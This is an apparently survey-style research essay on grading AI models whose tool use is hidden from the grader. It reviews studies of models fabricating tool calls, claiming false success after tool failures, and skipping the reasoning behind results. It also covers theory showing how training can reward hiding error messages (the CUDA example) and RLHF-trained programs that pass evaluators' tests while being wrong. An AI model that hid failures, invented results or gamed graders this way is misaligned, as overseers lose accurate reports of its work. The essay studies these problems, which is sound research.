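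Gorbett and Jana used AUROC to measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the exam questions in MMLU, the score's average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

The capability gap here is the difference between the two models' accuracy on the same benchmark. On MMLU, the score's usefulness was almost uncorrelated with this gap (0.12, $p = 0.71$). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation was 0.63 ($p = 0.03$), so verifiers with a larger lead did better. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no significant trend. All of these results are tentative, because each correlation rests on at most 15 pairs built from the same seven models.

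Gorbett and Jana suggest that on MMLU it matters more that the two models were trained differently, because they then make different mistakes. Their results for individual pairs suggest another explanation, that a verifier may need to know the subject well, however much the other model knows. All eleven pairs with one of the two most accurate verifiers, including pairs from the same model family, scored at least 0.69. The four pairs with weaker verifiers scored no more than 0.58.

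The study is only indirectly relevant to hidden tool work. It compared different verifiers, but all of them read the whole question and answer, and no model used a tool. It also didn't test the usual situation in scalable oversight, where the verifier is less accurate than the model it checks. Measuring a verifier's surprise at an answer is also different from asking it to judge whether the answer is correct. When asked directly whether an MMLU answer was correct, the verifiers scored 0.52, which is close to guessing.

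On the mathematics problems, having the verifier solve each problem itself and comparing answers worked much better than measuring its surprise (AUROC 0.90 against 0.62). The verifier could do this because each question contained everything needed to solve it. A verifier may have learned in training that the United States entered the war in 1941, but it cannot determine what Priya spent without the expense records.

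## Does the written reasoning still explain the answer once a tool does the work?

A grader who can't redo a model's work can still read the model's explanation of it. If the model writes out a full proof, the grader can check each line without trusting the model. Researchers have found that models sometimes leave out the argument once a program has supplied the answer, which weakens this check, and sometimes describe tool calls that never happened, which makes it fail.

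### A search in place of a proof

In a competition mathematics example from *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The numbers 6 to 11 work, because $6 \times 9 + 7 \times 8 = 10 \times 11$.

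The model began with algebra. It called the smallest number $n$, assumed the two largest numbers formed the third pair, and found $n = 6$. Then it wrote a Python script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for each $n$ up to some limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave all three sets, which is the right answer.

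But the question asked for every such set, and a finite search can't rule out one that starts above the limit. A short argument can. The third product is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$, the product of the two largest numbers. The other two products add up to at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$, which uses the four smallest numbers and pairs them to make the sum as small as possible. So any solution needs

$$2n^2 + 6n + 2 \le n^2 + 9n + 20$$

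This simplifies to $(n-6)(n+3) \le 0$, so $n$ can't be more than 6. Those few lines and a script that checked six values of $n$ would have made a complete proof.

Gemini at least mentioned its script, but o4-mini disclosed less on another problem. The problem asks how many squares of a 7×7 board a chess piece can visit without repeating one, if it moves like a king but must change columns on every move. The answer is 43. o4-mini derived an inequality showing only that a full tour takes at least seven moves, then claimed that a "sharper" counting argument gives 43, without giving the argument. It added that one could find a suitable path by computer search or by hand, so a reader can't tell whether it ran a search. The upper bound has a short proof. Every move switches between odd and even columns, and the even columns have only 21 squares, so the piece can visit at most 22 squares in the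 odd columns, or 43 in total.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term tool-induced myopia for cases where a model picks the right tool and the code runs correctly, but the output replaces reasoning that the solution needs. The term doesn't cover using code for a long calculation within a complete argument.

### Seven models with and without code

To measure how common this is, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems that Python helps with but can't solve alone. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter, and evaluated them on four measures.

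Accuracy is the share of correct final answers. The other three measures use only solutions that reached the correct answer, so that they compare reasoning and not success. In the pairwise comparison, GPT-5 reads two solutions by the same model, one written with the tool and one without, in random order. It scores both for faulty logic, unsupported assumptions, bad strategy and errors in algebra or arithmetic, and the solution with the lower error score wins. For missing steps, GPT-5 breaks a reference solution into steps and calculates the share that the model's solution leaves out. The last measure comes from a process reward model, a smaller model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps to judge whether each step is correct.

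All figures below are percentages, and the arrows run from the version without the tool to the version with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Missing steps | Step-checker score | Comparisons won with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
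| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| **Average** | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

On average, the tool improved the answers but made the written solutions somewhat worse. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common for nearly every model.

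### How consistent is the decline?

The paper's abstract says that models without the tool win comparisons "up to 41.5% more often". That figure is a relative difference, and it comes from GPT-4.1 mini alone. Its solutions without the tool won 58.6% of comparisons and those with the tool won 41.4%, which is a ratio of about 1.415 and a difference of 17.2 percentage points.

The abstract also says that reasoning "consistently deteriorates", which is too strong. Missing steps increased for all seven models, though by only 0.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most, won more comparisons with the tool than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash got a better score from the step checker when it had the tool.

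Each measure has weaknesses. A correct solution can take a different route from the reference, and nearly half the reference steps were missing even without the tool. Among models working without the tool, GPT-5 got the lowest score from the step checker and GPT-4.1 mini the highest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such checkers have trouble with long solutions from strong models.

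Looking only at correct solutions may also have biased the results. If each version was scored on the problems it solved, the tool version's score included extra problems that the model couldn't solve without the tool, which were probably harder. Claude Opus 4 solved 40.5% of problems with the tool and 28.0% without it, so the extra problems could account for part of its 20-point drop with the step checker.

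GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions and counted the missing steps, and it was also one of the seven models. Any preference for its own style would have little effect on the comparisons, since each is between two solutions by the same model, but a preference for text that looks like a proof would affect them. Two of the researchers checked its selection on 40 problems. Of those that GPT-5 had classed as helped but not solved by code, both researchers agreed with the classification for 76.2%. For some of the rest, running a program may have been a good way to get the answer.

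The researchers also read some of the correct solutions themselves. For each model, they picked the ten with the most missing steps among those that had lost the comparison and that the step checker had flagged. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of these. The rate among ordinary correct solutions is presumably a good deal lower, since these were the most suspicious ones.

However, the averages may understate the effect when a model uses code, because GPT-5 ran code on only 73.7% of the problems. On the rest, there was no reason to expect its two solutions to differ much.

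The gap between the two versions generally grew with the number of tool calls, but this is only a correlation. Harder problems probably lead to more calls, and they may also lead to patchier arguments. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found no link between missing steps and the length or complexity of the code, which rules out one alternative explanation but not problem difficulty. Separating the effect of tool calls from that of difficulty would require varying the number of calls allowed on the same problem. The differences between models don't show a simple pattern, since Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of problems and still won the most comparisons.

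The study measured how much of an argument appears in the solution. It is relevant to the problem of hidden tool work but doesn't test it directly, because nobody checked whether graders miss more errors when less of the argument is written out. A model like GPT-5 also reasons privately before it answers, so it may have worked out a step without writing it down. A grader who sees only the solution can't see the missing step, whether or not the model worked it out.

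### Reasoning that helps find the answer

Using code doesn't necessarily reduce a model's written reasoning. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* that the models that reason best with code also more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. When they added examples of these habits to the training of three models, two improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gained 6.3% after training on examples and 10.7% after reinforcement learning.

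Their reward depended only on the final answer, like the one Feng and colleagues used for ReTool. That reward can encourage a model to check its code, because checking helps it get the right answer. But it gives the model no reason to prove that $n$ can't exceed 6 once the script has found all three sets.

### Training a model to show its argument

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one was to tell the model, in a sentence in the prompt, to treat code output as a hint and derive the solution mathematically.

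The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions with the extra sentence in its prompt. It then created the rejected solutions by rewriting parts of the preferred ones to rely on code output and skip steps. Both solutions in a pair had the same answer, so the training rewarded only the difference in reasoning.

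| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Missing steps | Step-checker score | Wins against the ordinary tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 88.6% | 54.4% |
| With the tool | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | – |
| With the tool and the prompt | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| With the tool and DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% | 58.2% |

With the prompt, the model lost most of the accuracy that the tool had added. With DPO, it kept that accuracy, left out fewer steps than even the version without the tool, and won 58.2% of comparisons. Its accuracy gain of 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000, could easily be chance. Both remedies lowered the step-checker score.

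DPO may also have made the model better at hiding its use of code. The instructions for writing the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", and the researchers had found that similar phrases often come just before a program's output replaces an argument. A model could learn to avoid those phrases without reasoning more carefully, which would leave the grader with fewer clues. The drop in missing steps suggests that GPT-4.1 learned more than new wording, but the researchers tested no other model.

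### Tools that never ran

The code did run in these cases, but a model can also describe tool use that never took place. In April 2025, Transluce, a research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training models to reason makes them invent tools more often. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then left that tool out. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it couldn't do the task. Another model judged whether the response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

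With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 34.8% of requests. The rate was 41.4% after reinforcement learning on tool use without written reasoning, and 90.2% when the same training included a reasoning step before each call. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied mainly to the reasoning step.

The trained model that reasoned had also learned the task much better than the other trained model, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so it may have invented more tools because it had picked up the habit of using them more thoroughly. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on school mathematics without tools also raised the rate.

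The effect was much smaller in the newer Qwen3 models, which let users turn reasoning on or off. With no tools available, turning reasoning on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. DPO reduced the heavily trained Qwen2.5 model's rate from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its reward on real tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

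When a model reports results from a tool that never ran, the software around the model is sometimes largely the cause. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 older models and found that they did this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The software let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and when a model did so, the software accepted the answer without running the tool.

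Human graders can miss it when a model describes a tool result without running the tool. Three people judged 100 runs against short descriptions of each task, and they mostly agreed with one another. Gurram then compared their majority verdicts with a program's check of what the tools had done. The people and the program disagreed on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could verify, and in eight of these the model had described a plausible result without running any tool. When Gurram looked at what the tools should have returned, the evidence supported the program in 16 of the 18 cases and the people in none.

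A mistaken tool call is easier to find than one the model only claims to have made. *StateMirror* (2026) reports 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 80,036 runs of a coding agent. Each of these calls either failed when it ran or was rejected by the agent's software, so it left an error in the log. If a model claims to have run a test but never did, the log contains no such error.

### Newer models under pressure

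Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each of 100 invented tasks, the model could see that a tool had failed, for example that a web page had timed out or a test program had crashed. People then marked whether the model's reply claimed a success it had no evidence for.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra made false claims in 25.0% of replies and Claude Sonnet 5 in 34.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, made them in 6.0%, so being more capable didn't make a model more honest here. But the three larger models in the study rarely made false claims when the request was neutral or merely urgent. Nearly all of their false claims came when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers (a rate of 85.0%) or asked the model to conceal the failure. The overall figures are therefore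 a poor guide to how often these models make false claims without such pressure.

When models had to reply in a format that stated the task's status, their evidence, any limitation and the next step, the false-success rate across all six models fell from 22.8% to 0.8%. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. Zhu and colleagues didn't include tasks in which the tool worked, so they can't rule out that the format also makes models doubt good results.

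Sethi and colleagues got a similar result by instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash, in one sentence, to state before answering whether the retrieval had worked. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

A false report can also affect what the model does next. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and claimed to see a payment confirmation that did not appear in the tool's output. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. Asking this agent for evidence might have stopped it, because it had none to give.

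Checking the written reasoning wouldn't have caught the mistake about Priya's spending. The budget script ran without an error, so the model could honestly report success, cite the script's output as evidence, and still have the wrong amount.

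## What does training reward when the grader sees only part of the work?

A grader's blind spots also distort the scores a model trains on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what a model learns from such scores. In one example, a ChatGPT user rates a reply without seeing the web pages the model read to write it.

### True return and apparent return

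In their theory, an attempt at a task is a sequence of states $\vec s$, which covers everything that happened. Each state has a reward, and adding up the rewards gives the attempt's true return, $G(\vec s)$. The grader sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$, such as a log. Several different attempts can produce the same log, so the grader has to guess which of them took place. $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$ is the probability that the grader assigns to attempt $\vec s'$ after seeing $\vec o$. The return as it looks to the grader is the average over those guesses:

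$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s')$$

Here $\vec o$ is the log that attempt $\vec s$ produces. Suppose two attempts produce the same log, but one is worth 10 points and the other is worth nothing. A grader that assigns them equal probability values the log at 5 points, whichever attempt produced it.

The standard formula for training from preferences depends only on the difference in value between two attempts. A grader with a partial view compares values of $G_{\text{obs}}$, but the training algorithm treats the choices as if the grader had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the algorithm therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant that doesn't change which attempt scores higher. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

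Lang and colleagues write $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for the average apparent return of a policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ for its average true return. Training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, but the developer wants a high $J$. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model.

### Looking better and paying to look good

An attempt's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks:

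$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over all the attempts a policy produces. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways a trained policy can go wrong, compared with the truly best policy.

In **deceptive inflation**, the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the grader. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fits this description. The definition concerns the grader's false belief, so it applies whether or not the model intends to deceive.

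In **overjustification**, the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return. The model gives up something of value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

By their Theorem 4.5, if no policy both looks best and is truly best, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that the grader's choices follow the standard formula, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best-looking policy.

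The proof relies on one equation, which holds for any policy:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, so the left side of the equation, and therefore the right, is larger for the trained policy. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or by how much.

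### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with a model that installs a driver for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the card for calculations. The grader sees a log. The model can run the CUDA installation normally, so that the log shows any error, or add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

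Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further $r$ points because users dislike it. The totals are 11 for installing both, 1 for stopping after the driver, −4 for a visible failure and −4 − $r$ for a hidden one.

If the log reports the driver and says nothing about CUDA, either the model stopped there or it hid a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the grader gives to a hidden failure. The grader then values the silent log at

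$$p_H(-4-r) + (1-p_H)\cdot 1 = 1 - p_H(5+r)$$

A visible failure gets −4. Hiding errors therefore scores better than showing them when $1 - p_H(5+r) > -4$, which simplifies to

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect this threshold, because success looks the same with either command. If $r$ is 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a grader who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would still, on average, reward the model for hiding its errors. If users dislike hidden failures more, so that $r$ is 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

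The table shows the averages when CUDA installs successfully half the time, $r$ is 1 and the grader thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either thing.

| After installing the driver, the model… | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training chooses the last row, although showing errors is better for the user. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

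A more suspicious grader can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the model should stop after installing the driver and collect 1 point. If the grader is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, it estimates that stopping is worth −4.4 points. It correctly estimates that trying to install CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5 points, so training favors the attempt even though it will probably fail. The model makes the attempt only because stopping looks suspicious, which is called overjustification.

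In this example, the model decides whether to discard errors before it knows if there will be any. Training can therefore favour discarding errors even if the model never knows about a particular failure. The same could be true of a script that filters out failed results before the model reads its output.

Lang and colleagues also simulated the training with an artificial grader, varying $r$ and the grader's belief. The trained policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted. In a similar example with different software, the results matched the prediction in all but four settings. The simulations included a hidden tool result but no language model or human grader. Because the artificial grader followed the formula by design, the results mainly confirm the calculation.

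### When feedback fits more than one goal

Developers could try to correct for the grader's limited view. If they knew exactly what the grader believes after each log, the training algorithm could take that into account when it interprets the grader's choices. Theorem 5.2 describes what would remain uncertain even then. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all of the grader's choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

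Here $c$ is a constant, and $G'$ is a change in returns that comes from changing the rewards of individual states. For every log, $G'$ must average to zero under the grader's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, the grader can't tell a successful installation with error messages switched on from one with them switched off. Both are actually worth 10 points. If the grader thinks they are equally likely, you can infer only their average value, 10, from its choices. Values of 0 with messages on and 20 with messages off would lead to the same choices, however many comparisons of this kind the grader made. A model trained on those values would hide errors, because when half of installations succeed, hiding errors would appear to be worth 8 points on average and showing them −1.5.

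The other example has no such ambiguity. The model installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so it looks as if the model stopped after Python. A "verbose" setting reports success, but in a long message that the user would rather not see. The value of stopping can be worked out from the grader's choices about other logs, which each have only one possible explanation. The value of a silent success then follows from the average value of stopping and silent success.

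Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases:

| Task and chance of success | Grader's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training that models the grader's view | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Attempts CUDA, shows errors | Stops | Stop |
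| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stops | Uses default setting | Use default setting |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Uses verbose setting | Uses default setting | Use default setting |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and the correction gave the best policy in three. The theory explains two of those successes, both in the NumPy example. Lang and colleagues attribute the third, the CUDA case with a 10% chance of success, to luck, because the ambiguity was still there.

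A grader can't always solve this problem by making better choices. Suppose a careless installation method always produces the same log, and a careful one usually produces that log too but occasionally fails visibly. Training favours the careless method if the grader prefers the log, and favours failing if the grader prefers visible failures. Lang and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that sometimes no pattern of choices by the grader leads to the best policy.

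### How much the theory assumes

These environments have only a handful of states, and the simulated correction was given the grader's exact beliefs. Real beliefs vary from person to person, and nobody can list what a grader believes about every possible run of a large program. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the grader's beliefs cause small mistakes in the inferred returns, but only when there is no ambiguity. In a follow-up paper, Lang and Forré find that the ambiguity disappears if the model of the grader's beliefs is complete, but they concede that developers don't even have a list of the features people care about.

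The theory also keeps the grader's belief fixed while the model changes. If the grader instead knew that the model always hid its errors, it could infer an error from a silent log as reliably as from an error message. Lang and colleagues prove that a grader who reasons perfectly and knows both the policy and how the environment works gives the right score on average, so $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, even though individual scores may still be wrong. They call this case unrealistic. The grader would need to know the current policy throughout training.

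Real graders probably fall somewhere in between. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. The study was about beliefs in what the agent could do, not what it had hidden, but it suggests that developers can influence $B$. Warning a grader that silent logs often hide failures might push the grader over the 83% threshold. The CUDA example with a 10% chance of success shows that too much suspicion also has drawbacks.

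The theory also assumes that the model sees the full state and only the grader's view is limited, but a model may never see the results that its own script discarded. Training would still favour scripts whose output looks good, as the CUDA example suggests, but the model would be less able to adapt its behaviour to what went wrong. *RLHS* (2025) broadens the theory by arguing that the same kind of problem arises whenever people are very uncertain, including about the future consequences of an answer. It proposes collecting feedback after simulating those consequences.

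### What happened when researchers trained language models

The best-known experiment on this question used models far weaker than today's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after training. The judges had three minutes for an answer about a story averaging 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes for a program, which they could read and run.

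Training made the answers more convincing but barely more correct. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
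| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the story questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming result is closer to hidden tool work because the reward covered only a small part of what each program did. In training, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

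After training, the model's incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote and were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less.

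Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported problems serious enough to cast doubt on much of this evidence. On the story questions, the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short excerpt from the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Since it usually couldn't find the right answer, it could learn little except how to sound right. According to Chandna and colleagues, one of the original authors said that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. But those judges had other help, and the original paper didn't mention the restriction.

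Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model failed to learn, but don't fully explain the original decline in accuracy.

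The replication is also hard to apply to hidden tool work. In every version, either both the model and its grader got the full story or neither did. The most relevant test would give the story to the model and withhold it from the grader, which is the situation the theory describes. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short and that a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. The programming result still supports the theory, but these flaws may have inflated it.

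*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested how a model's beliefs about its grader affect its honesty, using an early and a late version of the model from the same course of reinforcement learning. Some copies of each version came to believe that their grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and other copies believed the reverse. These beliefs had little effect on the early version's honesty, but a much larger effect on how often the late version broke an explicit promise or fabricated reports in a task about falsifying logs. This suggests that further training made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought would earn a reward. The experiment varied what the grader supposedly rewarded, not what it could see, so it supports only one step of the argument.

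### Asking the model what happened

A grader whose log doesn't show whether the installation failed could ask the model. If the model always reported the information it had, the grader would be much closer to a full view. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how hard it is to get such reports and named the problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the questioner.

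*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formally defines the problem. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the model considers most probable. The definition covers partial observation, where the model may have a tool that the questioner lacks, as when the astronomer Johann Galle used a telescope to see Neptune, whose existence others had inferred from the orbit of Uranus. It also covers capability gaps, where both see the same data, such as raw distance measurements from a drone, but only the model can interpret them.

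Training might produce an honest model, which reports what it believes, or an evaluation simulator, which reports what the grader would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose we ask each whether the CUDA installation failed. If the log shows an error, both answer yes. If the model has hidden a failure and the grader assumes that the model simply stopped, the honest model still answers yes, but the simulator answers no.

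Friedl and colleagues prove two results about these models. One is that if the grader's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that fully masters the training task will be an evaluation simulator. In the example, a grader who marks "no" as correct after every silent log would penalise the honest model for telling the truth.

The developer might instead train only on cases the grader can check perfectly. The honest model and the simulator would then give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that, if the grader would make mistakes on any cases outside training, a method with no preference between equally capable models may still produce the simulator. The proof shows that this may happen but not how likely it is, so the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In practice, training might tend to produce honest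 models for reasons the theory leaves out. The theory also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world in the same terms. Friedl and colleagues don't propose a solution.

Looking inside the model might help, since the proof concerns feedback that depends only on behaviour. Researchers have trained probes, small programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. But *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) notes that methods that look for this information without human labels often pick up some other prominent feature instead. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had scored 99.3% (AUROC) at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing. The probe may have failed, or the model's internal activity may not have contained any sign that its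 programs were wrong.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes varying the oversight from weak to strong during training and telling the model how good it is each time. Once the model is in use, developers would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might encourage the model to use what it knows that the grader can't see. But no grader in training is ideal, so the model would have to extend the pattern correctly beyond the graders it trained with, and feedback on its behaviour can't guarantee that.

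Solving ELK would still leave out anything that the model itself never learned, such as Priya's refund.

Researchers are still developing good ways to test proposed solutions. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to find security flaws in code but hide them when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer. A useful test model has to keep its knowledge and resist attempts to extract it, and Finke argues that earlier ones fell short.

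## How well do judges do when they lack the model's tool or text?

A grader who can't rely on a model to report what it knows can ask a second model to argue against the first. To test this, researchers give a judge a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and count how often the judge picks the correct one. In several of these experiments, the models can read a text that the judge can't. Few experiments give the models a tool that the judge lacks, and in the one by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the tool is only a calculator.

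### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers and decides without help. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge reads both sides.

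Suppose the question is whether Priya exceeded her travel budget. A consultant assigned to argue "yes" can cite the script's total of \$12,000 and never mention the refund. In a debate, the model arguing "no" has a strong incentive to mention the refund, as long as it can see the expense records.

### Arguing about a text the judge can't read

Kenton and colleagues compared these methods in 2024 on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, all four far behind today's best. Each debate lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round.

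On three of the tasks, the debaters had an article, or an expert's explanation of the answer, that the judge didn't have. They could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if exactly those words appeared in the text. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than without help. But all of the judges, even the weakest, did best when they had the text and answered by themselves.

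Much of the help judges got may have come from the verified quotations, which gave them real pieces of the missing text. Kenton and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on one of the same tasks, in which judges did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

A passage cited from the article may not support the debater's claim. One debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters cited the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argued that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and so essentially the same thing. The other correctly took it as proof that they are separate structures.

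When the judge can't see a tool's work, debaters would quote a program's output instead of an article. A similar check could compare those quotations with the tool's log, if there is one. Without a log, if one debater claims that the prime-counting program printed 664,579 and the other claims that it printed 664,581, the judge can't tell which claim is true.

### When nothing is withheld

On the other six tasks, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Five of these used only text and covered exam questions, hard science, school mathematics, logic puzzles and common misconceptions. The table compares debate with direct answering, where the judge got no article.

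| Judge | Three tasks with a withheld text | Five text tasks with nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better ($p = 0.037$) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference ($p = 0.1$) |
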